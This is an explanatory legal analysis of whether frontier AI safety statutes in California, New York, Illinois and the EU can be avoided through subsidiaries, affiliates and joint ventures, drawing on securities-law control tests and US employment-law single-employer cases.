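# Could frontier AI safety obligations be evaded through subsidiaries, affiliates and intermediaries?

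## Whom frontier AI safety rules bind, and why company structure matters

Frontier AI safety obligations apply to the companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some come from statutes and others from promises the companies have made. They address a few very bad outcomes, in which a model helps someone build a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack with no person directing it, or escapes its developer's control. Few companies train such models. Lawmakers identify these companies by their revenue and the computing power they use, while the voluntary promises cover companies by name.

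Each of those markers applies to a company, but a developer can split into several companies, change owners, have another firm do the last stage of training, or sell only through resellers. Whether doing so would free it from its safety duties depends on how the rules define the company they cover.

### What the rules require

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes. All nine include four measures: the developer writes a safety framework, assesses its model's dangerous capabilities, takes steps to reduce the risk, and publishes the framework, often with redactions.

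American state laws go into more detail. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a framework as a set of documented protocols for managing "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The developer must describe, among other things, the capability levels at which it treats a model as dangerous, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it handles risks from its own internal use of the model. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

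When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and restrictions, and the largest developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, such as a loss of control over a model in which someone is hurt. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in both if the incident puts lives in imminent danger, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires large developers to undergo a yearly audit by an outside auditor with no financial stake in them. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents and publish a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving them.

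These are the main instruments:

- California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it was the first frontier AI safety statute in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing.
- New York's RAISE Act follows California closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, a summary of the bill, gives 1 January 2027 as the start of its coverage.
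- Illinois's SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, point out. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026); the framework and audit duties begin a year later.
- The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and reaches full effect by 2027. It places duties on the providers of general-purpose models, and stricter ones on providers whose models carry "systemic risk". Those providers must notify the European Commission, keep fuller documentation and meet cybersecurity requirements, as Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, summarise the Act.
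- Twenty AI companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024. Separately, CSIS lists five developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) that have agreed to let a US government centre test their models before release.

### The four parts of a scope rule

The statutory duties fall on a legal "person", and the law treats each company as a person separate from its owners. Each company holds its own property, signs its own contracts, owes its own debts and is responsible for its own compliance with the law. A business known as a single company is often a group of these legal persons: a parent, its subsidiaries and their subsidiaries. A duty that falls on one member of the group does not automatically fall on the others. Groups have ordinary reasons for this structure, such as tax, local licensing and keeping one venture's losses away from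 another, so having many subsidiaries is not a sign of bad faith.

A scope rule, the part of a law that settles whom it covers, has four parts. The threshold is the quantity or fact that brings someone under the rule. The attribution rule determines whether that quantity includes only one company's numbers or those of related companies too. The third part identifies who must write the framework and file the reports, and the fourth identifies who is liable if that does not happen. A rule can fail at any one of these points, even if the other three are sound.

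The three state laws use mostly the same wording to define whom they bind. A frontier developer is a person that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are, roughly, companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controller with it. The European computing threshold is ten times lower (DLA Piper, 2025).

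| | Threshold | Attribution rule | Who must act | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Adds affiliates' revenue | Frontier developer; large frontier developer for the heavier duties | Large frontier developer, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California, with a yearly audit in Illinois | Large frontier developer, up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
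| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A general-purpose model on the EU market; heavier duties above 10^25 operations or for high capability | Treats a firm that has a model developed, and markets it under its own name, as the provider | Provider | Provider |

The last column matters because the penalties don't cover every developer that has duties. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish transparency reports and report incidents. But the penalty clauses name only large frontier developers. Gluck describes California's clause this way, and the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly wrote theirs similarly. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue therefore has duties but faces no fine for breaching them. Dropping below the $500 million threshold removes both the heavier duties and the penalty, which makes the threshold, and the attribution rule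 attached to it, an obvious target for anyone trying to evade the rules.

The rules' coverage may also change. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law).

SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only model developers, whereas SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have placed duties on firms that supply computing power, as CSIS notes. Voluntary commitments have almost no rules on whom they cover, and no statute settles whether a company's promise extends to its subsidiaries or to a later buyer.

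### Avoidance, evasion and "avoision"

Lawyers, especially tax lawyers, distinguish avoidance from evasion. Avoidance means arranging one's affairs so that a rule does not apply. For example, a developer that stops a training run short of 10^26 operations lawfully avoids the state laws. Evasion means breaking a rule that does apply, usually while hiding the fact, as when a developer exceeds that threshold and reports a lower number.

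With corporate restructuring, it is harder to know in advance whether a developer has lawfully avoided a duty or breached it. Suppose a developer splits into two companies, each with revenue below the threshold for heavier duties. If the law counts the companies separately, the developer has avoided those duties. If a court combines their revenue, the duties applied all along, and the developer has been in breach since the split.

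Yew and colleagues study "avoision", conduct that falls between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. Other scholars had already applied the idea to copyright, labour and employment law. Yew and colleagues "red team" the EU AI Act, attacking it on paper as a security tester attacks software. They list only manoeuvres that comply with the letter of the law, run against its intent in some way, and are economically rational, for example because they cost less than compliance.

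The economic criterion is the difficult one for frontier developers. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the Act costs as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, or adds as much as 17% to development costs, while fines for breaking it run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. A company with revenue above $500 million can easily afford €400,000, but 17% of a training budget in the hundreds of millions is a substantial expense. The state penalties are also small relative to revenue, since a first fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of group revenue for any developer large enough to owe it. A developer that restructured to avoid the state laws would probably be trying to escape the audit, the publicity or the delay rather than the fine.

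The taxonomy has three tiers, which differ in how much of the law still applies once the manoeuvre has worked:

- Scope: the firm gets out of the Act altogether. It might run its models outside Europe and have a person there turn the output into a decision, then argue that no AI output is ever used in the EU. The precedent that Yew and colleagues offer is seed producers who, once the EU regulated genetically modified crops, used radiation and chemicals to breed similar crops that fell outside the definition.
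- Exemptions: the firm stays within the Act's reach but claims a carve-out. It might label commercial work as research, or call a model open source while withholding important parts of it. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a scientific research exemption from whaling rules.
- Categories: the firm accepts regulation but aims for a lighter class of it. It might train a small model to imitate a large one and so stay under 10^25 operations, choose benchmarks on which its model looks weak, or argue that some other firm is the provider. Under European data protection law, Microsoft argued that schools, and not Microsoft, had to answer students' requests for information about their data.

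Keeping a model small has different effects under different statutes. In Europe, a general-purpose model below 10^25 operations falls into a lighter category but still carries the basic duties. Under the state laws, keeping a model within 10^26 operations takes its developer out of scope, so no mandatory duties apply. But a frontier developer whose revenue falls below $500 million stays in scope and loses only the heavier duties.

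Yew and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is hypothesis. In June 2025 they reported "little documentation of avoision in the wild" under the AI Act, so they argued largely from precedents in other fields. They also allowed that courts, which had not yet interpreted the Act, might reject some of the strategies. The precedents provide little evidence about company structure in particular. The seed and whaling cases concern what an organisation did or how it labelled its work, and in neither did a company divide itself. The Microsoft dispute is closer, since it was about which of two organisations held a legal role, but the schools were real customers, not Microsoft's creations. Their examples also include failed attempts, by several defendants in US patent cases, to shelter money-making work under an exemption for experimental use.

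### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that regulation should apply to large AI developers as organisations, whatever the properties of any single model. One of their reasons is that computing thresholds track risk badly. SB 1047 would almost certainly have missed OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024 that could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It is also open to dispute whether to count the computing used to produce synthetic training data, or whether to count repeated work twice when engineers restart a failed run from an earlier checkpoint. A developer could use these ambiguities to stay just under a threshold.

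They prefer a trigger such as spending. Their sample clause covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the prior calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. This avoids disputes over computing power, but it makes the rule depend on where one company ends and the next begins.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the resulting objection themselves. A developer acting in bad faith might create several companies and parcel out its research spending so that none of them crosses the line. A group that spends $2.4 billion could give $800 million to each of three companies, and the sample clause, read literally, would reach none of them. (They offer the clause only as an illustration, and elsewhere in the paper they speak of groups of closely related entities.)

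Other fields of law already have ways of dealing with evasion through corporate structure, and Ball and Ramakrishnan name four. Veil piercing lets a court hold owners liable for a company's debts. Substantive consolidation lets a bankruptcy court pool the assets and debts of related companies. Labour law's integrated enterprise test treats nominally separate companies as one employer, and banking regulators use common control tests to reach the companies behind a bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect similar techniques to work even better on frontier AI, because only five to ten American firms produce frontier systems and a bad-faith split by one of them would be particularly obvious.

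A regulator would probably see through such a split, but might lack the power to undo it. An attorney general who knows that three companies are one business can still lose in court if neither the statute nor the case law gives a ground for combining them. Veil piercing and substantive consolidation deal mainly with who pays once there is a debt to collect. The integrated enterprise and common control tests bear on attribution, and so on whether a duty arises in the first place. A regulator with only the first two could use them to collect a fine from a parent company, but not to show that its divided subsidiaries owed a safety framework.

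The argument from small numbers also weakens as more firms train, finish or resell powerful models, because any one odd corporate structure will stand out less. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves think dangerous capabilities could spread to many firms behind the frontier, and they call the resulting gap in coverage perhaps a more concerning objection than evasion.

The reply is therefore a prediction, but it can be checked against the record of employment law. Some American employment laws apply only to employers with more than a certain number of workers. This has long given businesses a reason to split up, and courts have had to decide when to treat the parts as one employer. If courts have done so reliably, and employers have mostly stopped trying to avoid the laws this way, Ball and Ramakrishnan's prediction is well supported. If the courts' tests have proved slow, uneven or easy to plan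 around, frontier AI law would inherit those faults along with the doctrines.

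## How state laws count the revenue of a corporate group

The California, New York and Illinois laws all add affiliates' revenue to a developer's own before applying the $500 million threshold, so a group can't get under it just by putting its model training in one company and its customers in another. How far this rule reaches beyond that simple case depends mostly on the meaning of "control", which none of the three laws defines.

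### The definitions, clause by clause

The three laws define an affiliate in identical words. The codified New York text, the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), uses the phrase "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with", which covers a developer's parent, its subsidiaries and the sister companies that share its parent. The definition also covers control held indirectly through "intermediaries", meaning companies in the chain of ownership, such as a holding company between parent and developer, rather than resellers. Adding more companies to that chain therefore does not take an affiliate outside the definition.

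The laws count the gross revenue that a developer and its affiliates "collectively" had in the previous calendar year. They do not limit the count to revenue from AI or to sales in the state, so if a supermarket chain controlled an AI lab, the chain's grocery sales would count.

The laws also lack a rule for sales within a group, and the word "collectively" could fit either counting them or leaving them out. The difference could matter near the threshold. Suppose a lab licenses its model to a sister company for $200 million, and the sister company sells access to the public for $350 million. Adding the two companies' revenue gives $550 million, which is over the threshold. The consolidated accounts that corporate groups normally publish leave out internal sales and would show $350 million, which is under it.

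Timing is loose too. The revenue is last year's, but the affiliates are apparently whoever they are today. On that reading, a lab that a big company buys in March becomes large on the day of the purchase, because its new owner's revenue for the previous year now counts. (Illinois gives such a lab 90 days before the audit duty starts.)

In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used or intends to use the required computing power. Illinois uses the present tense, covering a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" such a model. A company that trained one large model in 2026 and then stopped is clearly a frontier developer in California and New York, but could argue that it no longer is one in Illinois.

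The New York act, as published by the State Senate, places its safety duties on "a frontier developer" or "a large frontier developer" and uses the word "affiliate" only to count revenue. The Illinois law does the same. An affiliate's revenue can therefore make a developer large, but the affiliate itself does not have to write a framework, report incidents or pay fines. The law firm Davis Polk likewise describes New York's enforcement powers as applying to large frontier developers.

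### Parent, Lab, Tuner and Seller

A hypothetical group of four companies illustrates the rules. Parent owns the chips and has $3 billion a year in revenue. Lab trains models and has no revenue. Tuner fine-tunes Lab's models, and Seller sells access to them. Parent owns all of Tuner and Seller, but its stake in Lab varies from example to example.

Suppose Parent owns 100% of Lab, and Lab uses Parent's chips to train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold. Lab is a frontier developer because it trained the model. Parent controls Lab on any reading of "control", so Parent is an affiliate and its $3 billion in revenue counts toward Lab's total. Lab is therefore a large frontier developer, even though it has no revenue of its own. It must write and publish a framework, summarise its risk assessments, report on its internal use of the model and, in Illinois, hire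 an auditor.

This simplest split fails, and so do variations on it. If Parent puts a holding company above Lab, it still controls Lab indirectly. If one founder owns all of Parent and moves Lab into personal ownership, Lab and Parent are under common control. If Parent sets up a second lab that trains its own model with more than 10^26 operations, the group has two large frontier developers, and both must comply.

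But the split does change who is responsible for the model. Lab's framework must describe how it protects the model's weights, and Parent runs the machines that store them. As an affiliate, Parent has no duties to the state, so Lab can follow its published framework only if Parent cooperates. If Parent doesn't, Lab has violated its framework and faces the penalty, though it has no income.

A regulator might try to reach Parent directly by arguing that Parent "initiated the training". Parent's board presumably approved the run, paid for it and assigned the chips. If that is enough, Parent is itself a large frontier developer. But the more natural reading is narrower. The phrase appears beside "has trained" and probably makes duties start when a training run starts instead of when it finishes. A regulator could plausibly try the argument but would be unwise to depend on it.

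### What "control" usually means

The state laws' definition of affiliate closely follows Rule 405 under the Securities Act of 1933, which American securities lawyers have used for decades. Rule 405 also defines control, as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, by contract or in some other way. The state laws do not define control, but a court would probably adopt Rule 405's definition, since judges usually assume that a legislature borrowing a technical phrase also borrows its settled meaning. California's Corporations Code has a similar general definition of control, but for some mergers and asset sales it uses a fixed test of more than 50% of the votes.

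Whether a shareholder has the power to direct a company is a question of fact, with no fixed percentage. A shareholder with a majority of the votes normally has that power, because the majority elects the board. Below a majority, courts look at whether the shareholder runs the company in practice. In *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994), the Delaware Supreme Court treated a shareholder with 43.3% as controlling because it had dominated the board's decisions. In 2025 Delaware's legislature narrowed the definition for its rules on conflicts of interest, so a minority shareholder now needs at least a third of the votes, as well as real managerial power, to count as controlling. These rules exist to protect other shareholders from unfair deals, so a court deciding whether a lab must publish a safety framework might reasonably find control more readily.

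### Half of Lab

Now suppose Parent and another company, Partner, each own 50% of Lab and appoint half its board. Partner has $100 million in revenue. If Parent is an affiliate, Lab is large. Otherwise, Lab's counted revenue is at most $100 million and the heavier duties don't apply.

Existing legal tests lead to opposite results here. Under the federal rules on notifying large mergers, holding 50% of a company's voting shares is control, so both partners control Lab. Under a test of more than 50%, neither does. The result under the power-to-direct test is less clear, because each partner can block a decision but neither can make one alone. A court would look for something that gives one partner the final say, such as a casting vote or the right to appoint the chief executive. Being Lab's main chip supplier would probably not be enough, as long as Lab could rent chips elsewhere. A chip contract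 that gave Parent a say over which training runs go ahead would be much stronger evidence.

New York and Illinois have another way to reach this arrangement. Both define "person" with a list that ends in any other nongovernmental organisation "or group of persons acting in concert". The phrase is in Illinois's enacted text, Public Act 104-0538. California's law has no such phrase, and its definitions, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces in full, don't include "person". A California court would have to rely on the word's ordinary legal meaning, which certainly includes companies and probably doesn't include loose groups of them.

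The phrase could apply in two ways. Parent and Partner, acting together under their joint venture agreement, might be a single "person" that owns all of Lab and therefore controls it. That person's revenue would be $3.1 billion, and Lab would be large whichever partner has more control. The phrase could also apply to the developer itself. If Parent and Lab trained the model as a concerted effort, they might together be the "person" who trained it, and the duties would fall on both.

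The idea has a precedent in federal securities law, where investors who agree to act together in buying or voting a company's shares must disclose their holdings as if they were one person. Still, there are good arguments for reading the phrase narrowly. It comes at the end of a list of organisations and may cover only informal associations that have no legal existence. Courts also tend to read penalty provisions cautiously. The wide reading would also cover too much, because investors in start-ups routinely sign voting agreements. If each agreement created a controlling "person", a small lab with three large investors would have to count the revenue of all three, even if none of them had any say in what it trained. A court seems more likely to apply the phrase to a two-party joint venture than to an ordinary set of investors, but the question is open.

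### Thirty percent and a set of vetoes

Suppose instead that Parent owns 30% of Lab and can veto its budget, its choice of chief executive and the release of any new model. Whether Parent controls Lab then depends largely on who owns the other 70%. If one founder owns it, the founder controls Lab, and Parent's vetoes look like ordinary protections for a large investor. If thousands of small shareholders own it, Parent may win most shareholder votes with only 30%, and with the vetoes it comes close to running the company.

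The scope of the vetoes also matters. A right to block a sale of the company or an issue of new shares mainly protects an investment, while a right to block the annual budget or a model release affects how Lab operates from month to month, which is closer to directing its policies. Even so, a veto only lets Parent block decisions, so Parent couldn't use one to make Lab start a training run.

If Parent is not an affiliate, Lab's counted revenue falls from $3 billion to zero, with no partial amount possible. Lab then has only the lighter duties of a frontier developer, which carry no fine.

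Whether that is evasion depends on whether Lab is really independent. California's legislature knew it was leaving small developers lightly regulated. It stated in the act's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. An independent Lab with no revenue is the kind of company the legislature chose to leave for later. To get this result, Parent must also give up the power to direct what may be its most valuable asset. It can recover some of the commercial benefit by contract, for instance with an exclusive licence to Lab's models, but each extra term that limits what Lab may do is also evidence of control.

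New York is the best placed of the three states to settle the question without a lawsuit. Its act authorises an office in the Department of Financial Services to make implementing rules, which could define control. The department's licensing rules for cryptocurrency businesses already presume that a holder of 10% or more of a company's voting stock controls it. If the office adopted the same presumption, Parent's 30% stake would make it an affiliate unless it persuaded the office otherwise.

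For now, labs have to decide for themselves whether they count as large frontier developers. Those that do must register in New York by 1 January 2027, and on 17 November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced a new unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Is an affiliate a "third party"?

Under all three laws, a developer "deploys" a frontier model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. A frontier developer must publish its transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) likewise describes a duty to post the report before making the model available to third parties. But none of the laws defines "third party", so it is unclear whether Lab deploys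 a model by handing it to another company in the group.

The laws exclude giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation (or, in Illinois, research). Fine-tuning is development, so giving the model to Tuner is clearly excluded.

Seller's case is harder. If Seller is a third party, Lab must publish its report by the time Seller gets the model. If Seller is not, Lab could argue that the handover was internal and didn't require a report. Seller has never trained a model, so it isn't a frontier developer and doesn't have to publish a report when it sells access. If Lab's argument is right, the model reaches the public without anyone having to publish a report.

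The argument is weak because it treats the companies as separate when identifying who trained the model and as one when identifying who received it. Either view, applied consistently, would require a report. If the companies are separate, Lab deployed the model to Seller. If the group is one person, that person trained the model and deployed it to Seller's customers. A court could also find that Lab makes the model available to the public through Seller.

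The wording slightly favours treating affiliates as third parties. The legislatures had a defined term for affiliates and could have excluded them from "third party", but did not. In Illinois, the audit clause requires the auditor to be a third party and separately bars either side from having a financial interest in the other. If "third party" already excluded affiliates, that ban would be partly redundant, though it would still cover shareholdings too small to give control.

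The same problem arises if Parent uses Lab's model in its own business. New York and Illinois require large developers to send the state summaries, by default every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If Parent is a third party, Lab has deployed the model and must produce a transparency report; otherwise, Parent's use is internal and belongs in the summaries. Lab should not be able to avoid the report by treating Parent as internal and also leave Parent's use out of the summaries by treating it as a third party.

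### A fixed threshold for control

A legislature could remove most of this uncertainty by defining control with a numerical threshold. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal statute (Ball, 2025), one company controls another if it holds at least 25% of the votes, can appoint most of the board, or has a controlling influence in some other way. These three tests closely follow the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, the basis for the banking tests that Ball and Ramakrishnan mention.

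| Parent's stake in Lab | Power-to-direct test | Ball's draft |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Affiliate | Affiliate |
| 50%, with an equal partner | Uncertain; in New York and Illinois the partners may count together as one person | Affiliate, and so is the partner |
| 30%, with vetoes | Uncertain; depends on the vetoes and on who owns the rest | Affiliate, if the 30% carries votes |

Ball's draft counts research spending instead of revenue. Its safety framework duty applies to a developer that, together with its affiliates, spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the previous 36 months. The sample clause in Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper sets a threshold of $1 billion in a single year and does not mention affiliates. Suppose Parent spends $900 million in one year on chips and power for Lab, and Lab spends $300 million on staff and data. Read literally, the sample clause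 covers neither company. Ball's draft covers Lab during that year, once the two companies' combined spending reaches $1 billion. It may also cover Parent, because its definition of a developer includes a company that sets the objectives of training and directs the training, even if another company does the work.

The draft counts a company's spending together with that of its "affiliates under common control". On a strict reading, that phrase covers only sister companies and leaves out the parent. The drafters almost certainly didn't intend this, but a lawyer for Lab would raise it.

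### Minority investors in AI labs

A low threshold covers Parent at 30%, but it also covers investors who don't direct the company. Under Ball's definition, four shareholders with 25% each would all control a lab. An investor with 25% of each of two competing labs would make them affiliates of each other. Each lab would then need to know the other's research spending to work out whether the law covered it, and rivals have good commercial and antitrust reasons not to share that figure.

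Few of the best-known stakes would be affected. Microsoft put its holding in OpenAI at about 27% in October 2025, after OpenAI reorganised. That figure counts all shares on a diluted basis, whereas Ball's 25% refers to votes. A stake can also easily fall below 25%. If OpenAI issued new shares to others amounting to 8% of the enlarged company, a 27% stake would shrink to 24.8%. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held about 26% after the reorganisation, but it also had the right to appoint the board, so it would have control at any percentage. Google had 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights, according to court filings that *The New York Times* reported in March 2025. Both labs earn far more than $500 million themselves, so neither's status depends on its investors.

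An investor's revenue can determine whether a smaller lab counts as a large frontier developer. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, bought about 11% of the French developer Mistral. That is well under 25%. But if Mistral trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and came within New York's jurisdiction, a presumption of control at 10% would add ASML's revenue, more than €28 billion a year, to Mistral's own. Unless Mistral could rebut the presumption, it would have the duties of a large frontier developer whatever its own sales, while ASML would have none.

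Investors would adapt to an ownership threshold. In American banking, many keep their stakes at 24.9% or take non-voting shares to avoid being regulated as the bank's owner. AI investors could do the same, and those who wanted to direct a lab would then rely on contracts, which the threshold doesn't measure. Ball's third test, controlling influence, covers such cases, but it requires the factual inquiry that the threshold was meant to avoid.

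Much of the burden on passive investors comes from combining a low control threshold with a count of affiliates' revenue. A pension fund with 25% of a lab and billions in income would push the lab over $500 million. Under Ball's spending count, the fund would add nothing because it does no AI research, while Parent would add a great deal because it buys the chips. A state that wanted a low control threshold could therefore limit this burden by counting only affiliates' AI spending, or by letting an investor rebut the presumption of control by showing that it has no say over what the lab trains or releases.

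## When courts treat several companies as one employer

Under the state frontier laws, Parent's revenue counts toward Lab's only if Parent controls Lab, and even then Parent takes on no safety duties of its own. Labour law's integrated enterprise test, also called the single-employer test, can go further, because a court or agency that finds several companies are really one business can apply the law to all of them. Ownership is one part of the test, and the rest concerns how people run the companies day to day.

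### The four factors

The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles disputes between unions and employers, uses the test partly to decide which employers are big enough for it to take their cases. By the 1960s it was turning away disputes at radio stations with less than $100,000 in annual revenue, a threshold similar in kind to the frontier laws' $500 million.

WSIM, an Alabama station, had receipts below that threshold. When a union picketed it and urged its advertisers to leave, the station asked a state court to stop the union. The court could do so only if the Board would have declined the dispute. The union replied that WSIM was one of a group of stations that Charles Holt and the Holt Broadcasting Service owned and ran, and that the group took in more than $100,000. The Alabama Supreme Court considered only WSIM's own receipts and let the state case proceed.

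In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Radio Union v. Broadcast Service of Mobile* (1965), the justices reversed that decision. They accepted that the Board could treat nominally separate companies as one employer and add up their receipts, and they named four criteria:

- Interrelated operations: the companies share things like equipment, offices, staff or bookkeeping, or depend on each other's work.
- Common management: the same people run them.
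- Centralized control of labour relations: one person or office decides on hiring, firing, pay and discipline for all of them.
- Common ownership: the same people, or the same parent company, own them.

The justices found that the Holt stations met all four criteria. But their opinion is only about two pages long and doesn't describe what the stations shared, so it offers little guidance on groups that meet only some of the criteria.

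Later courts have mostly resolved such conflicts by giving the most weight to control of labour relations. In the Fifth Circuit's *Schweitzer v. Advanced Telemarketing Corporation* (1997), a parent called NRP owned 99.5% of a telemarketing company, ATC, and guaranteed its line of credit. All three of ATC's directors also sat on NRP's board. After ATC laid off a supervisor, Eunice Schweitzer, she sued both companies for age discrimination, and a jury found that they were a single employer. The appeals court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had let the jury weigh shared financing and thin capital, when it should have focused on which company made the final decisions about Schweitzer's job. ATC's staff did all the hiring and firing, and its vice president testified that NRP probably didn't know when ATC cut staff. The court did not decide whether the companies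 were one employer, but it plainly didn't regard near-total ownership as enough.

### Employers with fewer than fifteen workers

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, covers only employers with at least 15 employees. If companies were always counted separately, a business with 40 workers could escape the law by splitting into three companies. Title VII's definition of an employer doesn't say when to combine related American companies, so the federal appeals courts had to find a rule. Each of these courts sets precedent for its own region, or circuit, and they have not all chosen the same rule.

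Most courts have borrowed the Board's four factors. An influential early example is the Fifth Circuit's *Trevino v. Celanese Corp* (1983). Israel Trevino worked at a Celanese chemical plant in Texas, but his formal employer was Arthur Brothers, a contractor that supplied the plant with maintenance workers. He and other Mexican-American workers complained that the contractor kept laying them off while Anglo workers avoided layoffs by transferring to Celanese. Celanese managers had signed more than a hundred personnel documents for the contractor's workers, as if the managers were the contractor's own foremen.

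The trial judge ruled against Trevino without a trial and ordered him and his legal aid lawyers to pay $24,541 in fees for bringing a frivolous case. The appeals court reversed both decisions. It held that Trevino was entitled to try to prove that the two companies were one employer, but did not find that they were. Celanese was the contractor's customer, and the claim was plausible because of who had signed the paperwork. Together with *Schweitzer*, the case shows that under the four-factor test, a customer that decides on its contractor's layoffs is more at risk of being treated as the same employer than a parent that owns 99.5% of a subsidiary's shares but does not decide on layoffs.

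In *Papa v. Katy Industries, Inc* (1999), the Seventh Circuit rejected the use of the four factors in discrimination cases. James Papa worked for Walsh Press, which had too few employees for the discrimination laws to cover. Its parent, Katy, had subsidiaries with more than a thousand employees between them. Katy set Walsh's salaries, funded the company and had to approve any cheque over $5,000. When Katy ordered Walsh to close a production line, Walsh's president laid off several people, including Papa, who sued under the age and disability discrimination laws. The court decided the case together with one about a small trucking company whose group shared a payroll and moved employees between affiliates.

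The court found three of the factors vague and common ownership useless. It said that because the factors had no weights, the test could not decide a case in which they conflicted, as they did in both cases before it. It also objected that courts had copied the test from the Board, which used it for a different purpose.

So the court started again from the reason for the exemption, which was to spare very small firms the cost of learning the discrimination laws, complying with them and defending lawsuits. A rich owner doesn't change that, it reasoned, because an owner will close a small firm that can't pay its way: "rich people aren't famous for wanting to throw good money after bad." It therefore counts affiliates together in only three situations:

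- the business divided itself into smaller companies on purpose, to avoid the discrimination laws;
- a creditor of one company could pierce the corporate veil and sue the other;
- the affiliate directed the discriminatory act itself.

Both workers lost. Katy's order to close a production line led to Papa's dismissal, but it was not an order to dismiss workers because of their age.

The same court's 2020 decision in *Prince v. Appleton Auto, LLC* made clearer how narrow this rule is. Robert McCormick owned all or most of each of five used-car dealerships in Wisconsin. His management company hired, fired and promoted their general managers, kept their personnel records and issued them identical staff handbooks. The dealerships also advertised on one website. Shannon Prince, a salesman, claimed that his dealership had fired him because of his race. Under the four factors, he would have had a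 good argument for treating the dealerships as one employer. He lost because each one kept its own bank accounts, filed its own taxes and signed its own contracts. Under *Papa*, then, a group can run almost everything from one office without being treated as one employer, if its companies keep separate accounts and it did not split up to avoid the law.

### A split made to avoid the law

In *Nesbit v. Gears Unlimited, Inc.* (2003), the Third Circuit also declined to use the four factors, and it treated two closely linked companies as separate employers. Gears made transmission parts, and Winters, about a mile away, made rear ends for high-performance cars. Vaughn Winter Sr. was president of both. He and his wife owned Winters, while he held 10% of Gears and a trust held the rest for their children. Winters posted help-wanted signs and collected job applications for both plants. When Norma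 Nesbit, a machine operator at Gears, left work to see a chiropractor, the manager of Gears was on vacation, so Winter fired her himself. She sued for sex discrimination. Gears had fewer than 15 employees, so she needed to count the Winters staff to reach the threshold.

The court refused to count them because the companies had different products, managers, payrolls and accounts, and Winters bought parts from Gears at market prices. The court said the outcome might have been different if Gears had had no say in hiring its own staff, or if the companies had presented themselves to applicants as one company.

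The court kept two of *Papa*'s situations, the deliberate split and the parent that directs the discriminatory act, but replaced veil piercing with substantive consolidation, a doctrine from bankruptcy law. This doctrine applies when the companies' affairs are so mixed together that a court should not try to separate them. Signs of this include companies treating each other's workers as interchangeable, a parent covering a subsidiary's salaries or losses, and one company doing business exclusively with the other. The court called this remedy hard to obtain.

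*Nesbit* also sets out how to prove a deliberate split, which matters for AI developers because hardly any company will admit to one. The worker need only show that avoiding the law was a substantial reason for the split, not the only one. The company must then produce evidence that it wasn't. Useful evidence for the worker includes the lack of a reasonable business purpose, a division that makes little operational sense (such as two companies making the same product), and statements from people who know the industry. Winter had acquired his stakes in the two companies 17 years apart, so it was implausible that he had split one business in two.

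A Rotary club in Pennsylvania dismissed its only employee over a Facebook post about gender, citing a code of conduct that Rotary International requires its member clubs to adopt. In the Third Circuit's *Jenkins v. Harrisburg Rotary Club* (2026), she argued that Rotary International had directed the dismissal, so its staff should count toward the 15-employee threshold. The court accepted that she had some evidence of direction but held that staff can be combined on this ground only between a parent and its subsidiary, and Rotary International did not own the club. The decision is not binding precedent, but a company that dictates another's conduct by contract or as a condition of membership could use the same defence.

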